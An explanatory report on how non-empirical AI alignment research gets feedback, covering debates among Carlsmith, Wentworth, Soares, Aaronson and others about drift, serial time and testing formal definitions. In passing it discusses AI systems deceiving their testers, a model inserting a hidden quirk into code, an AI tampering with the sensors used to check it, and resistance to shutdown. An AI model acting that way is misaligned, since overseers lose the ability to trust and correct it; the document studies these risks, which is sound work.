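# Feedback and error correction in non-empirical alignment research

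## What non-empirical alignment research is and why people do it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Much of the research is experimental. Researchers train a language model, look at how its behaviour changes, and adjust. Non-empirical work has no experiment to run, either because the systems it concerns do not exist yet or because its questions are conceptual, such as what it would mean for a machine to have a goal. People who do this work need another way to find out when they are wrong, and people who fund or read it need a way to tell good work from bad.

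Most sciences rely on a feedback loop, a repeated cycle in which something outside the researcher's own opinion shows whether the last step was right. The Wright brothers are an example, which a commenter brings up under *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The brothers built gliders based on what others had written about aerodynamics, and began collecting their own data when they realised that much of it was wrong. They could settle questions about lift by testing gliders rather than by argument.

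### Three kinds of domain

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research fields by how people evaluate the work. In some fields, they mainly check whether a clearly defined number has improved. His standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts internet text. Some alignment research can be evaluated this way too. For example, a laboratory can count how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a task, and try to reduce that count.

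Carlsmith's category of normal science includes physics, biology and similar fields, where the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was conducted well or whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data. Experts still answer such questions fairly well, which Carlsmith attributes to experiments and the kind of formal methods mathematicians use. Work is harder to judge in fields that have less of these. For example, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle disputes between theories that make no testable predictions.

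He uses "conceptual research" to mean work that can rely on neither. The clearest examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. People think, argue and reach a view, but they get no later result that shows whether it was right.

This sorting depends on how research is evaluated, not on the kind of thinking involved, so some of the classifications are unexpected. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it is not conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its predictions and its mathematics. Mathematics counts as normal science because mathematicians are good at agreeing on whether a proof is correct. A forecast about the year 2040 is conceptual even though it has a definite answer, because nobody knows the answer when they need to judge the forecast. The classification also depends on when the work appears. In 2018 a group of researchers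 proposed "debate", in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Carlsmith classifies the proposal as conceptual research, but says it would have been empirical if it had appeared when someone could test it immediately.

Formal work on alignment is only partly conceptual in Carlsmith's sense. A proof can establish a theorem, but it cannot settle whether the theorem's definitions capture the intuitive idea behind them. That question is conceptual, and Carlsmith's impression is that much of the contribution of formal alignment work is supposed to lie in answering it. From here on, this report therefore uses *conceptual research* more broadly than he does, to mean all alignment research whose results people cannot check mainly by experiment at the time they have to judge them. This includes proofs and toy models, which are small, fully specified cases on which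 researchers try out an idea that they mean to hold more widely. Proofs and toy models are the main substitutes for experiment, but both leave open whether the formal object resembles any real AI system.

Carlsmith thinks the record of human judgement without those substitutes is weak, though not worthless. Analytic philosophers agree reasonably well on which papers are good but disagree on nearly every large question the papers address. Alignment researchers may not agree even on which papers are good. Carlsmith quotes a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, that the effective altruism movement had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe Yudkowsky or the alignment theorist Paul Christiano, when both were honest and nobody could tell who was right.

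### What the work consists of

Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents, goals, beliefs and abstractions are, for the sake of alignment. In worst-case algorithm design, which Christiano developed, a researcher proposes a training method and then looks for any plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. Threat modelling is the study of how an AI system could come to do harm. In 2019, for example, Hubinger and colleagues analysed how training might produce a system with an objective of its own. Safety arguments, often called safety cases, combine the available evidence into a judgement that a particular system is safe enough to build or use. Much of that evidence can be experimental, but combining it is partly conceptual, as it is for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

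Agent foundations is the least empirical area of alignment research. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and never once thinking "what I need now is to run an experiment". Altair explains that powerful agents do not exist and would be too dangerous to create for a test, while current models do not show the phenomenon in question. Altair thinks researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, and need to understand what follows from them rather than gather more data. Altair cites Alan Turing as a precedent, since his 1936 paper on computability probably owed nothing to experiments and greatly helped the people who later built computers.

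A commenter on the essay disputes both the explanation and the Turing precedent. The commenter argues that humans and language models that behave somewhat like agents already exist, and that a theory of agency that applies to neither is unlikely to apply to the first dangerous AI system. The commenter adds that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises neatly, and that Turing is an easy comparison to pick once one knows he succeeded.

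### Why trial and error may not be enough

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) makes the best-known argument for doing alignment research ahead of experiments. Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this works for alignment, humanity probably survives anyway, so people who want to lower the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it does not work.

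Two such cases were already familiar. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that the first system past the jump has to work on the first attempt, or a system might behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth gives more weight to more ordinary failures. In one example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they stop their programs from reporting errors, and the programs fail silently. Wentworth sees the same mechanism in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. Training removes some faults, but those the raters overlook are the most likely to survive.

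Testing also does little for someone who does not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, a user asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator to build in a garage, receives one that works, and never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol did make engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use. In Wentworth's last example, taken from Christiano, a machine can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure, but it cannot learn that way to help Bob work out whether he *should*.

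Soares imagines a country that is considering making Bob its dictator and tries him out as mock dictator of one town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good conduct is poor evidence of what he will do with an army. Soares argues that an AI system that really could seize power would be in a similarly new position. Predicting its behavior there from laboratory results requires a theory of how the system thinks, and most theories of complicated systems do badly the first time someone applies them in a new setting.

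All of this is argument by analogy, and it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Even if researchers have to get one critical attempt right, they could still learn a great deal from experiments beforehand. Nor does the argument show that theory would succeed where experiments fail.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) imagines very careful developers who start with an AI system of roughly human level that mostly accepts correction, and who try to improve it step by step until it accepts correction fully. Harms expects them to fail but denies that anyone knows they must. Harms roughly reduces Wentworth's five obstacles to three, and puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a jump in capabilities, 50% from deception, and 70% from confusion about what the developers are aiming for. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.75 × 0.5 ×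 0.3, or about 11%. Harms offers this figure as thinking out loud. Independence is doubtful, and if the obstacles tend to occur together, the chance of escaping them all is higher than 11%.

They disagree mainly about what behaviour can reveal. Harms compares the developers to a teacher who sets a pupil harder and harder algebra tests; at some point the teacher may fairly conclude that the pupil knows algebra. Wentworth replies that training on outputs rewards a model for appearing to search its own mind for hidden schemes, whether or not it does so, and that people who measure an easy stand-in for something hard usually end up measuring something else. So as of October 2025, Wentworth still held the same position as in 2022.

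### Research that takes years in sequence

A separate argument is that some alignment research can't be sped up by adding people. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, supposes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, for example by 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the slow pieces. If AGI arrives two years sooner, they can't be finished, even if all 900 of the other person-years are completed in exchange.

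The figures are invented, but the argument requires only that one necessary piece of work cannot be finished in the time left once powerful systems arrive. Soares thinks such work is most likely to be theoretical. He points to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which seems to have required a researcher to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts. Sometimes a field has to wait even longer, until a new generation that grew up with the flawed concepts can replace them, and five years is not enough time to go through this three times.

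One commenter objected that all these examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, whereas engineering speeds up greatly in wartime. A reply in the same thread said that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, and that many people can work in parallel only once someone has invented a framework. Another commenter wondered whether a rough craft of alignment, good enough for systems near human level, might be enough at first, since those systems could then help with the next step. If so, the 25-year pieces may not be necessary.

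Soares never presented the argument about serial time as a sign of confidence in theory. The 2022 note calls for far more work on agent foundations but also warns against relying on it. By 2023, Soares no longer thought it feasible to finish alignment before the capabilities arrived, barring some feat of brilliance, and recommended stopping the development of more capable AI. On this reading, the need for serial time is mainly a reason to delay AI development.

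Since then the question has changed, because AI systems may do much of the research. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that in growth models, adding researchers usually speeds up progress without limit. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to repeatedly find, install and test improvements. A million automated AI researchers would likewise have to wait for one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Copies of a single model also tend to share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

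That supports Soares's argument to some extent, since many AI researchers brought in at the last moment could not simply make up for lost years. But the same limits would also slow down the research that makes AI more capable, and Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied how tight they are. The argument is also weaker for pure theory, because a machine that thinks faster than humans could do 25 years' worth of human thinking in less time.

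### The case for waiting

Many researchers would rather wait, because stronger models will make the same questions easier to answer. The Wright brothers' experience supports this view. One commenter uses it to mock the idea that inventors should solve steering before they build anything that flies, since the brothers solved the control problem quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. Something similar has already happened in alignment. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test hypotheses they could once only discuss, about deceptive models and methods for supervising AI.

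He therefore proposes that AI systems first automate empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate, and then use it to develop better ways of judging conceptual research done by AI. His goal is a system that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that reaching it requires no major conceptual advance that can't be tested by experiment, and asks how much untestable conceptual work went into building rockets or nuclear reactors. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will require a lot more conceptual research. His disagreement with the advocates of early theory is therefore mainly about when that research should be done and whether humans should do it.

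The first step of the plan looked realistic by 2026. Anthropic (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best method they found outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But these tasks were scored, and work of that kind is the easiest to evaluate and therefore to automate.

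Reports about theory were more modest. In the spring, David Africa (2026) tentatively estimated that automation of well-scoped mathematical and theoretical work would trail automation of empirical machine learning by 6 to 12 months. In March, a contributor to the discussion *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026) found the tools good at simple empirical tests and otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus". AI systems have become far stronger at mathematics since then, and both judgements are probably out of date for problems that someone has already stated precisely. They may be less outdated for the work of deciding which problems to state.

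People who oppose waiting doubt that AI will be able to help with alignment before it becomes dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate, because revenue offers a fairly objective final test of it, while alignment research has only fallible human judgement. Soares agrees that alignment will be much easier with an AGI to study, but replies that destroying the world will be much easier too. People can be pessimistic about waiting without having faith in the theory done so far. A commenter under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026) guesses that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to a solution.

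Waiting would not remove the need to judge conceptual work, either. If an AI system produces a theory of agency that nobody can yet test, somebody still has to decide whether to believe it. Carlsmith points out that this may be harder than judging a human colleague's paper, because readers can usually assume that the colleague was at least trying to get it right.

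## The charge that research without feedback drifts into private frameworks

When nobody can test a theory, its proponents may develop it for years without finding out that it is wrong or useless. Critics of alignment theory believe this has already happened. They say researchers settle into a framework, a set of concepts and assumptions they use to pose and answer questions. The work then drifts, developing by its own standards without getting closer to the truth or becoming more useful.

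### Aaronson's rule

Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, spent a year at OpenAI working on the foundations of AI safety. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Aaronson said that scientists need either a clear mathematical theory or data to make progress. Both are external to the scientists and can show them that they have taken a wrong path. Theorists of quantum computing worked for decades with hardly any relevant experiments, but they knew exactly what a quantum computer would be. Deep learning researchers have almost no theory that explains their success, but they can try things on an enormous scale and keep what works. Alignment researchers had neither for decades, and Aaronson thinks scientific progress is almost impossible in that position.

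Much of the early work struck him as a form of theology, because its authors reasoned from first principles about a being much cleverer than themselves. He did not mean this as an insult, and thought the subject almost forced them to reason this way. As an outsider, he would have felt bad saying that he saw no clear progress if many leaders of the field hadn't been saying it too.

Aaronson's closest parallel is string theory, which has neither experiments that bear directly on its questions nor a clear definition of the theory. Filan objected that parts of the mathematics are precise enough to fill a textbook. Aaronson replied that alignment researchers should learn from this, because string theorists made progress partly by breaking off small pieces that they could define and study separately.

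Some of the problems Aaronson (2023) has in mind in his talk *Reform AI Alignment* are purely theoretical. One is the "grue" problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Call something grue if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has seen fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", so a learner needs some other reason to prefer green. A model that behaves well in training and badly later raises the same difficulty in a more complicated form. Aaronson notes that the learning theory of the 1980s can't solve even the simple version, and he suspects that the answer has to do with sparsity, roughly a preference for hypotheses with few parts.

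Aaronson's rule permits theory, provided that it is clear enough for its author to discover mistakes in it. Researchers will usually get stuck if they try to prove a false theorem, but they can prove a true theorem about the wrong thing without getting stuck. Researchers in agent foundations can therefore satisfy the rule at every step and still drift into private frameworks.

Aaronson had first set out his position in a 2022 blog post with the same title as the talk. In it, he divided the field, half jokingly, into an Orthodox branch around Yudkowsky and a Reform branch that studies existing systems because they are one of the few sources of feedback about which safety ideas are promising. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the Orthodox already accept the point about feedback, and that it is one of their main reasons for pessimism, since people have a terrible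 record of solving problems without feedback. Kokotajlo also asked how studying the failures of the image generator DALL-E would show researchers which methods work on an AI system that may be trying to deceive them.

The dangerous case still matters even if it offers no feedback, and a researcher who switches to a case that does offer feedback has changed the subject unless something connects the two. Aaronson believes they are connected because he expects AI systems to be bad at deceiving people before they become good at it, which would let researchers watch the ability grow. In the interview he mentions a model that someone asked to write a sorting program with a hidden quirk in how it treated the number five. The model wrote a condition named "not five" that applied when the number *was* five. Aaronson grants that the problem would look hopeless if the ability to deceive instead arrived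 fully formed.

Kokotajlo's reply gives theorists a reason to keep working even if they are unlikely to succeed, but it doesn't make their results more credible. If people do have a terrible record without feedback, an untested theory deserves less trust, however important its subject.

### Two criticisms of particular work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, reviewed the field's main research programmes in 2023 and found nearly all of them disappointing. Christiano was then trying to formalise "heuristic arguments", which explain a system's behaviour without fully proving it. Aschenbrenner described this as trying to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". He respected Christiano but pointed out that almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often from crude hacks and hunches, and he expected people to align deep learning systems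 the same way. He was also very sceptical of abstract work on decision theory.

His argument is strongest where alignment resembles the rest of deep learning. Hacks succeeded in deep learning because researchers had a score that quickly separated the good ones from the bad. When alignment researchers also have a score, such as how often a model lies about facts they can check, trial and error will probably beat theory. Deep learning's record is a much weaker guide when nobody knows what to measure.

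Aschenbrenner still saw a use for conceptual work. He admired a project that looked for signs of honesty inside a model without relying on human supervision. He liked that the researchers first thought about which methods could still succeed once humans can no longer supervise the model, then tried one on current models. He criticized experimenters too, comparing the study of neural networks' inner workings to doing particle physics to secure a nuclear reactor that will start in two hours.

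Adam Shimi's criticism was angrier. He was responding to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), in which Yudkowsky praised a handful of researchers and described the rest of the field as a vast desert of work that seemed "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote that Yudkowsky and MIRI might be too attached to one framing of the problem. They had set out to understand ideal reasoning and decision-making, and stuck to that while deep learning transformed the field. Shimi imagined founders of cancer research who decide that only an advanced mathematical model of every process in the cell could produce a cure, find the model too hard to build, and announce that cancer is incurable. He had mentored three people who believed they needed far more mathematics before they could do anything useful.

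Shimi later apologised for stating impressions as facts, making the argument about status, and taking "fake" to mean that researchers were knowingly pretending. He also apologised for attacking MIRI's research, which he said had little to do with what was bothering him. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had meanwhile pointed out that the institute did not despise experiments, and that Yudkowsky's short list of good work included Chris Olah's experimental study of neural networks.

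So the exchange is poor evidence that MIRI's researchers refused to look at anything else. Shimi still thought there were real issues, and recommended a calmer comment by another researcher, Rohin Shah, about how MIRI looked from outside. Much of MIRI's public research was close to logic and decision theory. It had once run a machine learning programme, but had made it a lower priority, and the people working on it had left.

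That pattern fits attachment to a framework, but it also fits a considered view that the other approaches would fail. One participant in the thread compared Yudkowsky to someone working on ageing while other people keep offering treatments for cancer. Those treatments may be excellent and still do nothing about ageing. Critics therefore need evidence beyond persistence to show that someone is attached to a framework.

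The later history doesn't settle whether the charge is right. MIRI came to a bleak view of its own research and has recently produced mostly governance work and a book. A commenter under Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) complains that many people then wrote off every approach of this kind, and says that any serious attempt at alignment needs the broad goals of agent foundations.

### How a framework closes itself off

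The charge is more convincing with a mechanism that explains the drift. Nobody has measured one, but the disputes of these years contain enough examples to outline a plausible sequence of steps.

The drift starts with vocabulary. Researchers coin terms, often rightly, because ordinary words are too vague for what they mean. But a new term can also hide how little is new. "Shard theory", for instance, describes a trained network's values as a collection of separate influences that different situations trigger. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo complains that it isn't a theory or even a hypothesis. Taken literally, Ngo writes, it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that networks are bundles of heuristics. Ngo especially regrets this because a useful version of the idea exists.

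Next, criticism starts to take a lot of time and effort. When Shimi complained that MIRI had not justified its pessimism, Wentworth replied that Yudkowsky had spent years doing so in the *Sequences*, a very long series of essays on reasoning. Wentworth guessed that at least a quarter of the researchers at the organisations Shimi had in mind, and probably more than half, had never read the essays. He admitted that most of the material does not look relevant until one has read all of it. Shimi had read them and could not remember any case against aligning neural networks. Wentworth answered that the essays contain no specific case, but that they supply so much of the background way of thinking that the argument becomes unnecessary.

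Wentworth may be right about this, since some ideas do need long preparation. But it makes the essays hard to criticize, because any objection can be put down to the critic not having read them or not having understood them.

The effort needed to learn a framework also affects who stays. People who dislike the first few essays rarely finish a long series, so most of those who know the framework well probably found it persuasive early on. They then review each other's drafts and train newcomers. Their agreement looks like independent confirmation, but most of the people who would have disagreed had already left.

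Finally, researchers begin to choose problems because they can state them in the framework's terms. In the 2021 discussion, Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed making AI safe through mathematical proof and pointed out that people can already prove limits on the errors in a computer's arithmetic. Yudkowsky replied that arithmetic errors were never going to kill anyone, and that the properties people can prove about a neural network's numbers have nothing to do with safety. Omohundro also wanted to prove more ambitious claims, such as that a robot butler would never leave the premises. But a tractable question can easily replace the original one. Each answer leads to another question in the same terms, and nobody checks whether the work still bears on the first problem.

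All of these steps also happen in healthy sciences. Physics has a difficult vocabulary, years of training that put most people off, and problems that only insiders can state. But physicists also produce results that outsiders can appreciate without learning any physics, such as a correctly predicted eclipse or a working transistor. Jargon and self-selection therefore don't prove that a field has drifted, but they make drift harder to notice when such results are missing.

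### Researchers who do not "stack"

Evidence from inside the field comes from Soares, who observed that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, each strong newcomer starts work in a new direction. Soares saw no synergy between the programmes of Yudkowsky and Christiano. Wentworth's arrival did not really speed up either of them, Shimi's did not speed up those three, and Vanessa Kosoy, who develops a mathematical theory of learning agents, did not overlap with any of the four. Occasionally a leading researcher finds one or two people who see things the same way, and Soares thought that with their help and good support staff, the pace might double. Soares had tried a few ways to get leading researchers to work in the same direction, but none succeeded.

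A critic could take this as an admission that the charge is true. If nothing outside the frameworks made researchers converge, one would expect five capable researchers to end up with five private frameworks and be unable to use each other's work.

Soares instead attributes this divergence to how rare and scattered guiding intuitions are. The space of possible approaches is huge, and most people can only make progress where they have such an intuition, so a newcomer who has one will probably head somewhere new. Soares considers this healthy and thinks fields often begin that way, with later generations following whoever worked out something impressive enough. The worry is about time, because if every path would take 30 years to succeed, adding more paths would not produce a solution any sooner.

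Pursuing several paths at once helps a little if the paths differ in length. Suppose each path would take between 10 and 50 years, with every length in that range equally likely. One researcher would need 30 years on average. With three researchers on separate paths, the fastest would need 20 years on average, and with seven, 15. Extra directions bring sharply diminishing returns, and they don't help at all if none of the paths leads anywhere.

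Research could fail to build on earlier work in either of these situations, so that failure can't tell us which one the field is in. One researcher in the 2021 thread made nearly the same point about the field's work on decision theory and related topics, none of which had helped with their own research. The researcher thought that attractive puzzles might have distracted some people from the problem, or that those people might have had reasonable beliefs that the researcher did not share or had not bothered to understand.

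Yudkowsky thought Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, yet wished there were ten more people like him. MIRI helped to fund Stuart Armstrong, who got most of his support elsewhere, and Yudkowsky asked the institute to promote one of Wentworth's posts in its newsletter. Researchers could evidently recognise good work in frameworks other than their own, which would be unlikely if the frameworks were completely closed. But admiring a piece of work is easier than building on it. Soares's historical examples, such as Newton and Einstein, attracted followers because they had results that other people wanted to use. Soares reported that the leading figures in alignment had attracted one or two followers each.

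The field may have been too young to have followers. A commenter on Soares's post put its age at 10 to 15 years and thought that demanding new fields usually need 30 to 40 years to mature. That would explain the lack of followers, but the same explanation could be given for a field that was going nowhere. On this evidence drift is possible but unproven, and the lack of followers makes it somewhat more likely.

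### Whether thinking hard is feedback

Some theorists reject the premise that they lack feedback. In one online discussion, a commenter described the claim that the field has no concrete feedback about how to align systems at least as intelligent as humans as "to a significant extent disinformation". The commenter argued that people who think hard about an idea can tell whether it makes sense, and that researchers leave plenty of this kind of feedback unused. The commenter compared the situation to advanced mathematics, where the arguments are mostly verbal and few people can tell which statements are true, and said mathematics would be no less real even if a larger group of non-experts formed a confident but unfounded consensus.

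The commenter is right that thought can expose errors. A contradiction or a counterexample is as external as a failed experiment, in that nobody can wish it away. But mathematicians who disagree about a proof can fill in the missing steps until one side gives way, and if necessary they can translate the proof into a form that a computer checks. The commenter treats that translation as a large separate job, but the possibility of doing it still makes mathematicians more careful in their verbal arguments, and the philosophy of mind has no equivalent. And if a few people can see the truth while a larger group only thinks it can, a funder can't tell from the comparison with mathematics which group is asking for money.

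Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, explains why both sides are partly right. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) distinguishes two ways of judging an idea. One is to collect new evidence from outside, and the other is to use internal discernment, a sense of whether the idea is plausible, elegant, and consistent with itself and with what people already know. Byrnes regards discernment as a flexible human ability that works in any domain, including philosophy.

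In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes adds that people differ widely in discernment. In biology, highly discerning people work out the answer from hints and indirect evidence. Others still doubt it, so the first group keeps collecting more direct evidence until almost everyone is convinced. If seven lines of evidence for plate tectonics are not enough, a geologist can go to the mid-Atlantic ridge and look for an eighth.

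On this account, outside evidence is partly a social tool. The best scientists may not need much of it to reach the right answer, but a field needs it to make everyone else stop defending the wrong one. Byrnes concedes that philosophy, which lacks such evidence, never gets rid of its bad ideas the way science can. Worse, the field then never learns who was wrong, so those people can rise through the ranks and hire others like themselves.

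That is a defence of individual theorists but a serious criticism of theoretical fields. A researcher with good judgement may well be making progress alone, but colleagues with worse judgement will be just as confident, and the field has no routine way to tell them apart.

### Drift among experimenters

Experiments alone do not solve the problem. Wentworth argues in the 2024 essay that most alignment research has moved towards easy problems and away from those on which human survival is likely to depend. Yudkowsky similarly complained in 2021 that people like projects that are sure to produce a publishable paper, and that this preference rules out real research from the start.

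Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, two newcomers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on how to get an AI system to report what it really knows. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. When this happens across a whole field, it fills up with researchers like Bob. This doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, because funders can hardly tell whether the progress they see matters.

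Wentworth thinks individuals also flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a reason why the easier work is useful.

Measurements can also go wrong less obviously, when they rest on a false assumption that the researchers haven't noticed. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wentworth describes looking up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and finding one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both, get the same two figures, and conclude that biology is messy. Wentworth thinks one of the measurements rested on an unnoticed false assumption.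 Carlsmith replied, likely correctly, that an experiment can probably check this once somebody suggests it, but the check still depends on somebody making the suggestion.

The streetlight argument has had a mixed reception. Wentworth assumes that most researchers are searching in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, since it is reasonable to work on what one can solve. Another commenter pointed out that when GPT-2 was writing articles about unicorns, nobody could tell whether it was a first step towards general intelligence or a soon-forgotten amusement. Aaronson compares alignment to the P versus NP problem in computer science. Researchers have not solved it, but they have solved many problems that he thinks anyone would have to solve on the way. This suggests a fair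 standard for easy work like Bob's, which is that the results are worth having if every route to the goal passes through them.

The selection effect also applies to theorists, since one who can produce a steady supply of small theorems is in the same position as Bob. One of Wentworth's remedies is to recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc into a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that the field's habits don't pull them back to easy questions. This might work, but it would also cut them off from the people most likely to tell them they were wrong, which is the problem Aaronson began with.

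### Signs of drift

People need signs visible from outside a research programme to tell whether it is drifting or just slow. The best sign that it isn't drifting is that someone who doesn't share its framework uses its results. If a researcher with different assumptions uses a result to solve a problem of their own, the result has value beyond the group that produced it. Praise is weaker evidence, and use by the author's students is weaker still.

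A quicker test is to have the researchers state their main claim without any of their own terms, and then ask whether an informed person could disagree with it. Ngo complains that shard theory, stated plainly, is something many machine learning researchers already assumed. A claim that passes this test may still be false, but critics can at least evaluate it.

Another test is to trace the current problem back to its origin. The shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI system that will let people switch it off, passes easily because anyone can see why it matters. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that, as far as he knew, every attempt to solve it had failed. Such repeated failure is a good sign about the question, because it means that researchers agree on what would count as an answer and can see that they don't have one. There is more reason to worry if the last five papers answer only questions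 that the previous five raised.

A research programme in contact with something external should have a record of abandoned ideas, including conjectures that turned out false, definitions that did not work, and whole approaches. The reasons researchers abandoned them matter more than the number. Ideas given up because of a counterexample or an outsider's objection are better evidence of this contact than ideas that went out of fashion. Forecasts that could have failed are also useful evidence, if the researchers made any.

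Wentworth writes that people who flinch from hard problems will always find a rationalisation, and will promptly find another if argued out of it. This may be true of many people, but anyone who believes it can dismiss every defence of easier work as another rationalisation, including the correct ones. Aschenbrenner's blanket preference for experiments carries a milder form of the same risk, since it lets a reader dismiss a proof without checking what it proves.

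All of these signs take time to appear, so a two-year-old programme may show none of them. One can reasonably ask its researchers which signs they expect to see first, and by when. Soares's toy example of a path that takes 30 years complicates this, because someone on such a path might have little to show an outsider for the first 20.

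## Checking that a formal definition captures the thing it is about

Signs of drift take years to appear, but researchers can start checking a formal definition as soon as it is written. Work in agent foundations usually begins with an intuition, such as that a safe AI system would accept correction from its users. Nobody can refute an intuition while it is vague. Once someone turns it into a definition, others can look for cases that fit one but not the other.

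A commenter under Altair's essay *Agent foundations* gives an example of a definition that is too broad. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it accepts correction. In a sense, an empty Python terminal, the window where a programmer types commands, is corrigible, because it does whatever its user tells it to. The definition is clearly missing something, but in trying to say what, the commenter finds it harder to distinguish a corrigible AI system from a neat feature of a programming language.

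The survey *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example of a definition that is too narrow. Two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, byte for byte. No opponent can exploit it, but this definition of a trustworthy opponent excludes even a program that behaves identically and differs only in formatting. A later program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and a theorem of logic shows that two FairBots cooperate.

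Checking the proofs by computer reveals neither kind of fault. Levine imagines a tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one the mathematician had in mind.

### Neither mathematics nor science

Altair thinks people misunderstand agent foundations because it tries to understand a real phenomenon, agents, using almost entirely mathematical methods. This differs from ordinary science, in which researchers look for a theory that explains their observations and test it on new ones, and from ordinary mathematics, in which they derive theorems from axioms that don't have to describe anything real. Understanding agents this way seems possible to Altair because agency, like computation, does not depend on what the agent is made of.

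Altair also admits that agent foundations researchers don't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones. Computer scientists, by contrast, could largely stop checking their work against reality once they had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build.

The commenter who disputed the Turing precedent also argued that elegance is weak evidence that a definition applies to anything. People hear about the pure mathematics that later turned out to describe the world, because those stories are memorable, but not about the far larger amount that never did. Another commenter responded by listing ideas that came from thought rather than experiment, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal, and added that most experiments lead nowhere either. The first commenter replied that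 such ideas succeeded because scientists later compared them with observations and threw out the failures.

These positions are compatible. Thought can produce the right concept, but it also produces many wrong ones, so researchers need a way to tell them apart. The critic also points out that humans resemble the theory's agents in some ways but not in others. A useful theory would have to predict which, and Altair can hardly settle that question by thought alone.

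Altair clarified in replies that "experiments" had meant things like training neural networks, not all contact with reality, and described "constantly fretting" over whether the assumptions behind a conjecture match the world. Altair wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but didn't have one after a little over three years and would not be surprised if it took a few more. Another participant reported a successful prediction that language models could, without extra training, forecast sequences drawn from a theoretical ideal of simplicity, though the same participant called its link to agent foundations very loose.

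So even Altair accepts that the definitions must eventually be tested against the world. Until then, researchers need another way to tell a promising definition from a poor one.

### Definitions that survive optimisation

John Wentworth's test in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a stand-in for what people want stops being a good one once someone optimises for it. In the standard story, Soviet planners paid a factory by the number of nails, so it made tiny useless ones. When they switched to paying by weight, it made heavy lumps. Training an AI system applies far more optimisation than a factory manager can, so a definition of good behaviour that works in everyday cases may fail badly when a system searches for whatever scores highest on it.

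Wentworth calls a definition that keeps working under such pressure a True Name. In one example, an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio, and first makes sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside the device. But correlation measures only linear relationships. Suppose the internal signal takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the leaked signal is its square. The correlation is zero, yet an adversary who picks up a 0 knows that the internal signal was 0.

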